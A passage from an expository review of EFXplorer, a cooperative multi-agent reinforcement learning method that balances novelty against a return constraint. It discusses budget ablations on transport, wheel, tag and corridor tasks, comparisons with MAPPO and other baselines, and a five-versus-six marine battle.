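Oh and Kim also co-wrote a later paper, *Cooperative Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning via Epigraph-Form Guided Exploration*, published in November 2026, so the two studies are not independent. Its method, EFXplorer, seeks as much novelty as possible, provided the team's return does not fall below that of a recent policy, rather than adding novelty to the task reward. The epigraph form is a standard way of rewriting such a problem with an extra variable, which here acts as each agent's exploration budget.

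For each action, EFXplorer compares two numbers. One is the task advantage, or how much better than usual the team should do after the joint action. The other is the novelty surplus, the amount by which the agent's expected novelty exceeds its budget. The update follows whichever is smaller:

- If the task advantage is −2 and the surplus is 1, the update follows the task and makes the action less likely, however novel it is.
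- If the task advantage is 3 and the surplus is 1, the update follows novelty.

A higher budget lowers the surplus, so novelty determines more of the updates. Among episodes with above-average returns, EFXplorer picks the one with the most novelty and moves each agent's budget towards the novelty that agent achieved in it. If no episode qualifies, the budgets stay the same.

The paper illustrates this with the corridor task, in which eight agents earn reward for every step towards their goals but at most two can fit through the gap at once. If they all head straight for it, they collide and block one another. In one recorded episode, an agent near the gap avoided a collision by making a detour, which temporarily lowered the task reward while its novelty reward rose sharply. At other moments, when novelty was higher towards a wall or away from the goal, the agents ignored it.

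A jam at the gap may not be an equilibrium, because each collision carries a penalty of 1.5 and an agent might do better by backing away even if no other agent changes its behaviour. Taking the detour also differs from leaving a poor equilibrium, because the agent loses reward for only a few steps and recovers it within the same episode. A learner that takes future rewards into account can therefore learn to take the detour. By contrast, leaving (b,b) in the two-action game lowers the agents' average return over many training updates. EFXplorer's condition, enforced exactly and in small steps, would forbid this drop and keep the agents at (b,b). In practice, the method uses estimates and may break the condition by accident.

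The paper measures temporary sacrifices on two other tasks. In transport, four agents push a package too heavy for one agent, and in wheel, they turn a heavy rod at a set speed. The paper counts how often novelty determined the update for actions that looked worse than expected after one step but better than expected over a longer period. It then compares EFXplorer with a version whose budgets stay at their initial values. Returns are scaled so that random play scores 0 and a reference level scores 1.

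| Task and training steps | Updates decided by novelty: adaptive budget | Fixed budget | Return: adaptive budget | Fixed budget |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Transport, 3 million | 29% | 3% | 0.02 | 0.00 |
| Transport, 6 million | 80% | 21% | 0.76 | 0.16 |
| Transport, 9 million | 76% | 45% | 1.07 | 0.80 |
| Wheel, 3 million | 37% | 4% | 0.91 | 0.84 |
| Wheel, 6 million | 58% | 1% | 0.98 | 0.95 |
| Wheel, 9 million | 53% | 1% | 1.01 | 0.96 |

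This ablation is one of the cleanest available because only the budget rule differs. On transport, adapting the budget made learning much faster, though the fixed version had closed most of the gap by the end and was still improving. On wheel, the agents scored 0.96 under the fixed budget even though novelty had almost no influence, so the task needed little extra exploration.

In other ablations, keeping the budget at its low initial value suppressed exploration, while fixing it at a high value disrupted coordination. When novelty was added to MAPPO's reward in the ordinary way, a weight of 0.1 worked well on corridor, but 0.02 and 1 did worse. Replacing successor distance with visit counts, policy entropy or random network distillation also lowered returns, in agreement with the earlier study.

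The paper also compares different ways of measuring novelty. Measuring it on each agent's own state worked better than measuring it on the whole team's state, which the paper attributes to the difficulty of learning distances among so many joint states. Using each agent's observations also worked worse than using its own state, because observations include teammates whose behaviour keeps changing. The own-state measure cannot recognise new combinations of familiar positions, but it presumably worked better because agents could learn it reliably.

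EFXplorer also did better than HASAC, COIN and DiCO, a method that controls how differently agents behave. The comparison with HASAC is not a fair test of entropy bonuses, because HASAC had a much smaller replay buffer here than in Liu and colleagues' experiments (50,000 steps on corridor, compared with their million).

Comparing EFXplorer with simpler novelty rewards is more informative. Each method was run on tag and wheel at five settings, with five seeds per setting. EFXplorer averaged 1.00 on both tasks, while MAPPO with a fixed novelty weight averaged 0.99 on tag and 1.00 on wheel. EFXplorer reached a score of 0.8 slightly sooner, after 11.25 million steps versus 11.7 million on tag, and 2.25 million versus 2.61 million on wheel. These results show somewhat faster and steadier learning, but no better final behaviour. EFXplorer also takes about 1.7 times as long as MAPPO to train for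 the same number of steps.

The difference was much larger in a battle of five marines against six. After 20 million training steps, EFXplorer scored 0.80 and won 60% of battles, while MAPPO with a novelty weight of 0.1 or 1 scored about 0.3. EFXplorer's marines stayed together, drew a few enemies forward at a time and attacked when they had the advantage. With a weight of 0.1, the marines rarely discovered how to alternate between retreating and attacking, and with a weight of 1 they split up and fought separately. Both MAPPO teams had stopped improving by 10 to 15 million training steps, and their battles lasted about 14 steps, compared with 65 for EFXplorer.

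Here, how agents explored changed the tactics they learned, and a better joint policy existed. The weaker teams may well be in a poor equilibrium, since a marine that retreats while its partners charge may achieve nothing alone. Retraining one marine at a time would test this, and the fast simulator used for these battles makes that practical.
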